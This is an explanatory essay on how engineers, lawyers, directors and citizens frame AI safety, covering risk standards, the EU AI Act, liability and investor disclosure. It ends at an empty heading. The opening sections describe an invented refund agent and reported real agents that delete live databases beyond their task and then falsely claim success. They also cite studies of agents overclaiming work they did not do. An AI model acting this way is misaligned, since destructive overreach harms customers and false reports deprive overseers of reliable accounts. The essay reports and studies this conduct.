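# AI safety as risk, liability and trust: how law and business frame it and whom they hold responsible

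## One failure described by an engineer, a lawyer, a director and a citizen

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. This definition leaves open questions such as which harms count, whose job it is to prevent them and who pays when prevention fails. Researchers who build and test AI models tend to treat safety as a question about how the models behave. Discussions aimed at lawyers, company directors, investors or insurers usually focus on risk, liability and trust. People affected by AI often start by asking who gets hurt and who had a say.

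### The refund agent

In an invented case, a shoe retailer pays an AI developer for access to a large language model and builds a refund agent with it. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can look up an order, change a database and send money. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) say the difference is that the human user sets the goal and the agent works out the steps.

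One Monday a clerk tells the agent to clear a backlog of 400 refund requests. Some requests produce an error because the customers have duplicate records. The agent has a database password that permits deletion, so it deletes the duplicates, along with about 3,000 records that were not duplicates. It then reports that the database is in order and that it has paid all 400 refunds, when it has paid only 260. Nobody at the retailer checks for nine days. By then, customers are calling about missing refunds and staff can find no record of the customers' purchases.

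Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from the software company Replit had wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some of those firms could not find the records of people who had come to collect a car. PocketOS's cloud host later said it had restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours.

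**The engineer** wants to know why the model misreported. The deletion is fairly easy to explain, since the password allowed it and nothing required confirmation. The false report is stranger, because the agent's own log showed which refunds had gone through.

This failure is also common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave file-review jobs to agents running on twelve models, most of them near the frontier in mid-2026. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though reading a single line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final message either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. No prompt pushed the agents to lie, and the files were short enough for every model to read. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects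 about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is closer to the refund case than the file-review evidence. It analyses simulated customer-service conversations with models from around the end of 2025. In 4,029 retail conversations, the agents failed 895 times. In 47% of those failures, or about one conversation in ten overall, the closing message claimed a success that the database contradicted. In telecom conversations, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, this happened in only 3% of failures, though Advani wants more settings of that kind before attributing the difference to the check. Having a second model judge the transcripts helped little. The best arrangement scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork, because the judges took confident language as a sign of finished work.

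To explain the overclaiming, Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can make models favour whatever they expect graders to reward. A model may then be rewarded as much for appearing to finish a task as for finishing it. Their own experiment measures how often agents overclaim but does not test this explanation. User reports probably understate the problem, because users can only report the misstatements they catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures that users had described, agents misstated their own actions in 10.3% of cases.

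**The lawyer** reads the same log and looks for somebody who owed the customers a duty and breached it. An AI agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, so the duty must fall on someone else, such as the company that deployed it. The party in breach could be the developer, who may have known that its model overstates what it has done and failed to warn anyone, the retailer, who gave a refund tool the power to delete customer records, or the clerk, who believed the closing message.

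Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, works through a similar example, in which an agent handling a customer complaint leaks private data, and concludes that no single prompt explains the result, because one party wrote the default behaviour, another supplied the access and a third made the request. Reed and colleagues note that people are not absolutely liable when a machine or a human agent fails them. Liability depends on whether they could foresee the failure and what precautions they took. The engineer's statistics therefore matter to the lawyer too, because after a few published studies of false success, a retailer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

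Courts have not yet settled who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open" where the victims are consumers. By November, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* was under way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the case as a test of how far companies are responsible for what their models and agents do.

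**The director** sits on the retailer's board and asks about the company's exposure, meaning how much it stands to lose. It will have to pay refunds twice, pay lawyers and perhaps a fine, and it will lose customers. The board also has to decide how much to spend on preventing a repeat. Suppose it estimates that another such failure has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost £3 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × £3,000,000, or £60,000 a year. If a rule that a clerk must approve every deletion would cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to £15,000 a year, and the rule would be worth having for less than £45,000 a year.

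This sum leaves out the afternoon a customer spends on the phone, unless it leads to a claim against the retailer, a fine or a lost sale. Economists call a loss that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it an externality.

**The citizen** asks who was harmed and who agreed to this. Three thousand people lost their purchase history, and 140 are waiting for money. One deleted record held the address of a woman who has never bought anything from the shop but whose grandson once sent her heated slippers. When the manufacturer recalls the slippers in the spring, the retailer will have no way to warn her. None of these people chose the agent, and the retailer told them about it only by mentioning "automated tools" in the eleventh paragraph of its privacy notice. The citizen may also ask whether a shop should let an agent handle refunds at all, which the other three did not consider.

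### Framing, and three accounts of AI safety

All four descriptions could be true at once. They differ in framing, a way of describing a problem that selects some causes, victims and remedies and leaves out others. The idea comes from the social sciences, where Entman (1993), in *Framing*, brought together scattered uses of the word and argued that framing means selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable. Communicators can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though Entman did not expect every frame to do all four. In the lawyer's version of the refund story, the problem is an uncompensated loss, the cause is a breach of duty, the judgement falls on whoever was careless, and the remedy is damages. In the engineer's version, the problem is a false report, the likely cause lies in training, and the remedy is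 a check against the database. The engineer may pass no moral judgement.

Word choice can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme would "save" 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22% did. Entman adds that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because people rarely supply the missing alternative themselves.

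Three ways of describing AI safety recur often enough to need names:

- The **technical account** describes it as a matter of how models behave, why they fail and how failures can be prevented. This is the engineer's. Its vocabulary includes *malfunction*, a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, and *misalignment*, which for Bengio and colleagues means that an AI tends to act against what people intend or value, or against their norms.
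- The **legal and business framing** describes it as risk to be managed, liability to be allocated and trust to be kept. The lawyer and the director share it, though they use it for different jobs.
- The **societal account** describes it as a matter of who is affected, who benefits and who has a say. This is the citizen's.

Real documents mix these perspectives. Bengio and colleagues wrote a scientific assessment, but they also raise a commercial concern when they warn that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can "erode trust and impede adoption". The mixing has limits. *Astra* (2026) presents a safety framework as a blueprint for "institutionalizing trust" but excludes labour-market disruption from its scope.

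### The parties

The refund agent reached the customer through a chain of organisations, and different writers use the same names for them to mean different things. The **developer** is the organisation that trains an AI model. The **deployer** is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products. A **professional user** works with the system in the course of business. The **customer** deals with the business that uses the system, and a **third party** is affected despite dealing with neither the business nor the system.

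In EU law, a **provider** is the party that places a model or system on the market. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) also applies the term to a company that builds a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name, so the retailer is both a provider and a deployer.

| Party | In the refund case | Under the EU AI Act | Term in Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
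| Developer | The company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer |
| Deployer | The retailer | Provider and deployer of the AI system | Deployer, and also user |
| Professional user | The clerk, acting for the retailer | Part of the deployer | Professional user (the firm) |
| Customer | The person owed a refund | None of the six "operator" roles | Recipient |
| Third party | The woman with the slippers | None of the six "operator" roles | Recipient |

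The deployer and the professional user are the same firm here. They would be different firms if the retailer had bought the agent ready-made from a software company, as many retailers would.

Power is unevenly spread along this chain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the 272 experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median of 4 to 5 out of 5 for responsibility. They mostly gave 2 to 3 to the people affected, whom they considered the most vulnerable. One participant explained that such people lack the agency and leverage to reduce the risk.

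### Risk, liability, responsibility, accountability and trust

People often use these five words as if they were interchangeable. The refund case separates them.

**Risk** existed on the Sunday night, before anything had gone wrong. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and the director's calculation is a crude way to combine the two.

**Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear another legal penalty. It determines who pays the 140 customers. Where the law imposes strict liability, a company can be liable without having done anything blameworthy.

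**Responsibility** is a duty, held in advance, to make something happen or prevent it. If the retailer had told its head of IT to make sure no refund tool could delete records, that person was responsible for this from then on, whether or not any records were deleted.

**Accountability** is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If the retailer paid every customer in full but never explained to anyone why the agent had that password, it would have met its liability without being held accountable.

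**Trust** is a willingness to rely on something without checking it. It can be misplaced, as it was when the clerk trusted the agent's closing message.

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) combines trust, risk and liability in one scheme but still treats them as separate tasks: building trust, analysing and reducing risk, and allocating liability.

### Why each audience needs its own terms

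Lawyers look for a duty and for the person or company that owed it, because a court needs a defendant it can order to pay damages. AI agents make that defendant harder to identify. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an agent that many people run on their own computers, describes a "many hands" problem: when the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong group, the fault could lie in a vague instruction, the agent's planning, a plugin or the configuration. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know the use but may not know the weaknesses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that some risks arise only after someone has connected a model to particular tools in a particular setting, so the model's provider could not have anticipated all of them.

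Blaming the agent does not help. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". No rule or court decision backs his stated view yet, but that view fits the way lawyers generally approach the problem.

Directors have to pay for a confirmation step, a better backup or a second clerk from the same budget as new shops and lower prices. Being told that "the model sometimes overstates its work" is therefore of little use to a board until somebody estimates how likely a failure is and what it would cost. The estimates may be poor, but the board still has to decide, and leaving the agent as it is counts as a decision.

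Investors are even further from the failure. They cannot read the agent's log, yet they must decide today what to pay for profits that depend on failures that may never happen. Securities lawyers speak of **material risk**, a risk that a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. The failure at one shoe shop is probably not material to the developer. But thousands of businesses may have built agents on the same model, and the same flaw could surface in many of them in the same week. For the developer's shareholders, this is a **tail risk**, a very unlikely event whose losses would be extremely large. They can learn little about that risk from an average, so some will turn to the developer's **safety framework**, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Bengio and colleagues count twelve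 companies that published or updated one in 2025. An engineer would read the same document to see whether the tests are any good.

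## Risk: what follows from treating harm as something to be managed

The director in the refund case multiplied a 2% yearly chance of failure by a £3 million loss, and got an expected loss of £60,000 a year to compare with the price of a precaution. Much of risk management is doing this calculation more carefully and more often. But the result depends on whose losses it includes, and two widely used international standards differ on that.

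### Two definitions

ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises people who write safety standards. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards companies around the world follow. The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act defines risk with the same formula. Under Guide 51, a toaster that might set fire to a neighbour's curtains poses a risk even if the neighbour never seeks compensation.

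ISO 31000, a guide to managing risk in any kind of organisation, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, good or bad. A risk assessment of the refund agent should therefore include the chance that it clears the backlog and frees the clerk to answer the phones. The definition suits companies because it lets them weigh a lawsuit, a lost customer and a missed opportunity together.

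In practice, the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. The shoe retailer wants to sell shoes, keep its customers and stay out of court. The danger that the woman with the heated slippers will burn her feet enters its assessment only if it threatens one of those objectives, for instance because she might complain to a newspaper. ISO 31000 lets an organisation choose whether to make people's safety an objective, though a hospital or a fire service would have such an objective anyway.

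Guide 51 covers anyone who might be harmed, but fewer kinds of harm. A late refund, a lost purchase history or an unfair job rejection does not fit easily under health, property or the environment. EU lawmakers kept its formula for risk when they wrote the AI Act, but they also set out to protect fundamental rights. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on each tradition. It combines probability with the size of the consequences, counts good consequences as well as bad, and lists people and ecosystems alongside organisations among the things AI can harm.

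### The risk management cycle

NIST's framework sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It is voluntary, and the *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a handbook for banks from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, notes that no financial regulator has adopted it as a rule. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for running an organisation's AI work, covers many of the same topics, and a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. Suppose the shoe retailer had followed both before it switched on the refund agent.

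Under Govern, the retailer writes a policy on AI, names the person who is responsible for the agent and decides how much risk it will tolerate, such as one wrongly deleted customer record a year. ISO/IEC 42001 assigns this work to top management, which must also provide the staff and money.

Under Map, the retailer sets down what the agent is for, what it connects to and whom it could affect. Someone should notice at this step that a refund tool has a password that permits deletion. NIST treats the end of the step as the point to decide whether to go ahead at all. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation has to carry out a separate assessment of the impact on individuals, groups and societies, and take the results into account when it assesses its risks. That assessment will cover the woman with the slippers if the person writing it thinks of her.

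For Measure, the retailer could test the agent 200 times on a copy of the database with planted duplicates and compare each closing message with the log. If the agent deletes good records in four of the runs, the observed failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. NIST also wants users to write down the risks they cannot measure.

Under Manage, the retailer chooses what to do about each risk. It can reduce the risk by taking away the password, transfer it to an insurer, avoid it by dropping the agent, or accept it. ISO/IEC 42001 calls this step treatment and requires the organisation to state in writing which safeguards it has adopted, with reasons for including or leaving out each one on the standard's list. The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk.

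The retailer then watches the agent in use, audits its own procedures and goes back to Map whenever the agent gets a new tool.

NIST's framework lets its users decide how much risk to tolerate, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation write its own risk criteria. A retailer that decided 3,000 deleted records a year was acceptable could complete every step and be certified under the ISO standard, because the auditor certifies how the company manages AI, not whether a particular agent is safe or whether customers should trust it.

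NIST is now replacing the framework, and released a draft of version 2.0, titled *SI Risk Management Framework*, for public comment on 9 December (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI. The draft's emblem still shows the four functions.

### A register with three rows

Companies usually record the results of this work in a risk register, which lists each risk with a score, an owner and a plan. They often score a risk by multiplying its yearly probability by the loss it would cause. Here is part of a register for an invented company that sells hiring and payroll software.

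| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss charged to the company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing errors | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Payroll failure at every client at once | 0.001% | $10 billion | $100,000 |
| The hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 qualified applicants, who never find out | 100% | $0 | $0 |

A manager who sorts the register by score will give the billing errors and the payroll failure the same priority and will never reach the applicants.

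The tie is misleading because the company can pay for billing errors on this scale, which happen about once a decade, out of a year's profits, while the payroll failure would put it out of business. One way to show the difference is the standard deviation, which measures how far a single year's loss tends to be from the average. For a loss *L* with probability *p*, it is *L* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or $300,000 for the billing errors and about $31.6 million for the payroll failure.

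The two probabilities also rest on very different evidence. The company can check the 10% against its own accounts, but nobody can check the 0.001%, so the $100,000 score in the register is mostly a guess. Suppose the true figure is 0.01%, which would make the score $1 million. Even if a hundred similar companies ran for ten years without a single such failure, that record would barely help anyone choose between the two figures, because it would be about 99% likely at 0.001% and 90% likely at 0.01%.

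The $10 billion also includes losses the company would never bear. If everything it owns is worth $200 million, it cannot lose more than that, and after the bankruptcy its clients and their unpaid staff would bear the rest. The company's own expected loss is therefore 0.00001 × $200 million, or $2,000 a year, and the other $98,000 of the score is expected loss to other people. A board that considered only its shareholders' money would have reason to spend far more on the billing system than on preventing the payroll failure.

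The harm to applicants scores zero because the column counts only the company's losses. Under ISO 31000, that score is correct if the objective is profit. The harm happens every year, so low probability doesn't explain the zero. Difficulty of measurement doesn't really explain it either, since even at a modest $200 for each lost chance, the harm would total $1 million, ten times the score of either of the other risks.

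It would help to add columns for who bears the loss, how bad the worst case is and where the probability came from. Official advice on registers tends to start from the organisation's interests. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide to managing technology risks, including AI, alongside a company's other risks. Under the draft, organisations would state these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can divide resources between them. A company could record the harm to the rejected applicants under "mission" if their treatment conflicts with its mission, or under "reputational" if it expects that treatment to become known.

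### Developers' safety frameworks compared with older practice

The developers of the most capable models have to worry about losses more like the payroll failure than the billing errors, and their safety frameworks mainly address such losses. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared these frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Their criticisms come from two 2024 reviews, one by SaferAI, so the findings describe early frameworks such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

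Campos and colleagues report three departures from normal practice. Developers had no well-defined risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk that they commit not to exceed. They did not estimate their risks numerically, even roughly. They also did not search for risks systematically, which makes it easier to miss dangers that nobody at the company had thought of. Campos and colleagues consider the missing tolerance especially worrying. As models become more capable, the risk can keep rising and the safeguards can become less adequate without developers exceeding any limit they have set.

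Aviation does have a limit on acceptable risk, which the regulator sets and manufacturers have to meet. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Campos and colleagues likewise want AI developers to start with a maximum acceptable risk, or tolerance, and derive their tests from it. A developer would work out, step by step, how its AI could cause harm, and use this analysis to set two thresholds. One is for a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of danger such as a score on a hacking test. The other is for a *key control indicator*, a measurable sign that safeguards work. In their invented example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage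 below 1%. Once the developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the danger threshold and the safeguard threshold, the third follows. If it cannot meet the safeguard threshold, it must stop development until it can.

It is hard to translate 60% on a test into a risk of 1% a year in the world. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts to estimate each step, but they admit that such links are hard to establish with current methods. The result could be as unreliable as the 0.001% in the register. They reasonably answer that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chose, where outsiders cannot see it. Publishing even a bad number at least lets people challenge it.

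The proposal also raises again the question of whose objectives count. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage is an expected loss of $5 million a year, and most of it would fall on the companies that get hacked. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a "budget" that developers may use up, so it matters that they want regulators to set it through a democratic process, and developers to set it only while no regulator does.

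Safety frameworks have since become more common, and Bengio and colleagues' count of twelve companies covers 2025 alone. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025, agree to look for risks in a structured way, estimate the probability and severity of harm, decide in advance what they will accept, and make particular people responsible for the risks. On paper, this answers much of the criticism. But signatories are allowed to make their estimates in words instead of numbers, and to base their acceptance thresholds on what a model can do without saying how likely harm is, so the kind of limit used in aviation is still missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, signing also brings a weaker legal benefit than following an official EU standard would, because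 only a standard creates a presumption that the developer complies with the law. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

### The AI Act's risk tiers

The company that sells the hiring tool scores the 5,000 rejected applicants at zero, but EU law puts the tool in the high-risk level because of people like them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, sets out four levels of risk. The table splits the high-risk level in two because its two parts have different dates.

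| Level | Examples | What the law does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; "nudification" apps | Bans nine practices | 2 February 2025 for eight of them; 2 December 2026 for the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| High: uses listed in Annex III | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | Imposes duties on providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
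| High: AI in regulated products, Annex I | Safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Imposes duties on providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Requires disclosure | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for some systems already on sale |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters, most other software | Adds no duties specific to the tier | Not applicable |

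General-purpose models have their own rules, which have applied since August 2025 and depend on a model's capabilities.

The later dates for high-risk systems come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU's institutions signed on 8 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the day it took effect. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which would have set out how providers could comply. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had asked two European standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025, then by August 2025, and they missed both deadlines. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

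People disagree about whether the postponement fixed anything. National Law Review warned companies not to mistake it for a general pause. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said the EU had only gained time. Rejected job applicants in the EU must wait until December 2027 for the high-risk rules to apply, sixteen months later than originally scheduled.

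A system's tier depends mainly on what people use it for and isn't calculated by multiplication, as a score in a risk register is. A CV sorter that rarely makes a mistake is therefore still high-risk. The refund agent, which a clerk operates and which never talks to a customer, would be in the lowest tier, even though about one in ten retail conversations in Advani's simulations ended with a false claim of success. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect people's health, safety and basic rights, but it means that a low tier is no evidence that a system works.

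Sorting AI systems by use gives companies a reason to describe that use carefully. A system can fall into the high-risk tier by being a "safety component" of a product, a term the European Union narrowed in the July amendment. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by its provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that companies facing such categories will split up or relabel their systems to stay below the threshold, and that harm will move somewhere less visible instead of going away. Paz derives this from complex systems theory, and there is no evidence yet because the high-risk rules have not yet applied to anyone. Once they do, one place to look for it will be how providers describe the intended purpose of their systems.

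American officials sort AI by risk too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework with illustrative risk tiers for banks' uses of AI (OCC, 2026).

### Kaminski's argument

The law professor Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), noticed lawmakers in the United States and the EU settling on this approach and asked what they were giving up. Her argument runs roughly like this:

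1. The law has many ways to deal with a dangerous technology. It can ban it, make its sellers prove their case first, let injured people sue together, or treat the harm as a risk and require someone to assess and reduce it.
2. None of these is neutral. Each comes from other fields of law and brings along their habits, which Kaminski calls "policy baggage".
3. Risk regulation tends to assume that people will use the technology, and sets out to repair it. Kaminski borrows the word "techno-correctionist" for this from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin.
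4. Risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count. It tends to lose sight of the others, and often of the marginalised people who suffer them.
5. It can present policy decisions as technical ones. How many wrongful rejections are acceptable is a political question, but in a risk assessment it looks like a job for specialists, and the public gets little say.
6. It usually does not compensate anyone, and the light version now common for AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide when something goes wrong.

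When lawmakers call AI's harms "risks", they make a choice that has predictable drawbacks, but Kaminski does not conclude that they should give up risk regulation.

The claim that risk regulation assumes AI will be used is the easiest to test, and the results are mixed. The AI Act bans nine practices, NIST builds in a point at which to abandon a project, and Campos and colleagues would halt development when safeguards fall short. These are real exceptions, but the newest EU ban is partly a form of risk management. It applies to providers whose systems are meant to produce the forbidden images, and to those who lack reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A provider of an image generator with good enough filters may therefore continue to offer it. Most other systems are regulated on the assumption that somebody will use them, and the rules govern how.

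Kaminski's description of harms that resist counting may need amending, because the register left out the applicants even though their loss was easy to estimate. A company that entered only its own losses would leave them out even if it measured everything perfectly. A legal rule about whose losses count might correct this. Kaminski's description better fits other harms, such as a worker's loss of control over how she does her job, which is hard to measure in any unit.

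NIST's framework is an unusually clear case of politics in a technical document. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from it. Evidence about how AI systems behave does not settle whether misinformation belongs on a list of AI risks, so someone has to decide. A company that uses the framework to organise its testing may not realise that the list reflects such decisions.

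Some kinds of risk regulation can allow for public input. Kaminski distinguishes four models. The first is a heavily quantitative model that US agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. The second, from Britain, directs inspectors towards the biggest dangers. The third uses risk assessment as a form of democratic oversight, as in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study and disclose the environmental effects of their projects. The fourth, which includes NIST's framework, is enterprise risk management, which companies developed to run themselves. Much of Kaminski's criticism applies most strongly to this fourth model, the one business audiences know best.

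The best reply to these objections is that the alternatives often fail on AI. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short version of the argument, Kaminski grants that AI's harms tend to be systemic and large in scale, that victims may struggle to prove what caused them, and that some have not happened yet. Courts handle such harms badly. The rejected applicants, for example, do not know that software turned them down wrongly, so they will not sue, and the company will never get the feedback that lawsuits are supposed to provide. Even if one of them did find out, a lawyer might not take the case for $200. Protecting these people therefore requires someone to act before they apply.

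That is a strong case for prevention, but a weaker one for the kind most AI rules use, since regulators could also prevent harm by banning a system or by making a seller prove that its hiring tool works before anyone buys it. Kaminski recommends adding other regulatory tools to the impact assessments that regulators now favour, which seems right.

### What state committees wrote down

Kaminski worked mainly from laws and proposals. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) later studied what policymakers write before there is a law. For *Regulating AI*, they searched for official AI committees in all 50 US states and found committees in 31 and published reports in 18. They gave each report two scores in each of nine areas, such as health and education, one for AI's benefits and one for its risks. A report scored 0 if it left them out, 1 if it mentioned them in passing and 2 if it discussed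 them properly.

The reports scored higher on benefits than on risks, and the gap across states and areas was far too large to be due to chance. In government services, the reports together earned 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. In health, they earned 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. In agriculture, no report mentioned any risk.

Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database that draws on 65 documents, mostly from research.

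| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| AI that performs worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the research documents and in no more than 16% of the reports. So the committees mostly left out the severe but unlikely events that a risk register also handles badly.

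Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. The research documents are in the database because they were written to classify AI's risks, while the state reports were written for other purposes and ran from 5 to 100 pages. One researcher applied the final codes to all the reports. The test for individual risks was also lenient enough that a few of the smaller differences may be noise, although the gap between 0% and 48% probably isn't. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, before agents that could delete a company's database were in wide use, and a committee might write a different report today.

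The study supports Kaminski's point about the presumption of use. The committees consistently described AI as transformative and unavoidable, and hardly any considered slowing it down or refusing it. New Jersey's report called the learning curve "too steep to allow delay". Migineishvili and colleagues had read Kaminski and were looking for this pattern, but the quotations show it fairly clearly.

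The results fit less well for hard-to-count harms to marginalised people. Discrimination is hard to put a price on, yet the state reports brought it up about as often as the researchers did, and raised unequal performance between groups much more often. Migineishvili and colleagues object that committees tended to blame biased data and prescribe a risk assessment, without asking whether policing or lending was unfair before the software was introduced. The evidence supports this narrower complaint better than the claim that the harm went unseen.

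The committees also called for wide public participation. New Jersey's committee wanted the state to put underserved communities first. Of the 35 outside participants who informed its report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

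## Material risk: what companies tell investors about AI

The law requires a company that sells shares on a US stock exchange to tell investors about its main risks every year. The company lists them in the "Risk Factors" section of its Form 10-K, a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. These lists are public, and a company that leaves out something important can be sued or fined, so they are a good place to see which of AI's dangers companies regard as their own problem.

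### What makes a risk material

A company has to disclose a risk if it is material, which depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important. The US Supreme Court adopted roughly this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). It rejected a broader test that covered anything an investor *might* find important, because it feared that nervous managers would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company as a whole.

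Suppose the hiring-software company in the risk register sells shares to the public and is worth $200 million. A $1 million loss from billing errors would cost its shareholders about 0.5% of their investment, and few would sell their shares because of it. The payroll failure would leave them with nothing. Although that failure is very unlikely, a cautious lawyer would still mention it, because adding a paragraph takes little effort.

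If the software wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants every year, the shareholders lose nothing unless somebody finds out. Investors therefore care about the chance of discovery. If the company thinks that chance is worth mentioning, it will write something like: "Our products may produce inaccurate or biased results, which could expose us to litigation, regulatory action and reputational harm." The applicants appear in this sentence only as people who might sue. Filings generally mention harm to outsiders only when it could cost the company money.

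### Why lawyers draft the list defensively

Shareholder lawsuits usually follow a fall in the share price. The shareholders argue that managers knew about a danger and didn't disclose it, and the managers' best defence is to show that they did. Congress strengthened that defence in 1995 by protecting forecasts that turn out to be wrong, as long as the company attached "meaningful cautionary statements" to them. This protection does not extend to an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Because the company is liable for any material misstatement or omission in its IPO prospectus, the document describing the shares on offer, even if nobody meant to mislead, its lawyers have a strong incentive to list too many risks.

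A risk warning does not always protect a company if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over a risk factor warning that users' data might be misused. The shareholders said managers already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data. The Supreme Court heard arguments in 2024 but dropped the case without ruling, so the suit could continue.

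A vivid warning may also frighten off buyers, and a specific one may give an injured customer evidence that the company knew its product was dangerous. The safest warning is often broad enough to cover many possible lawsuits and too vague to alarm anyone. A rise in the number of AI warnings may therefore mean that AI has become more dangerous to companies, or that their lawyers are copying language from other companies' filings.

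### What 30,000 annual reports contain

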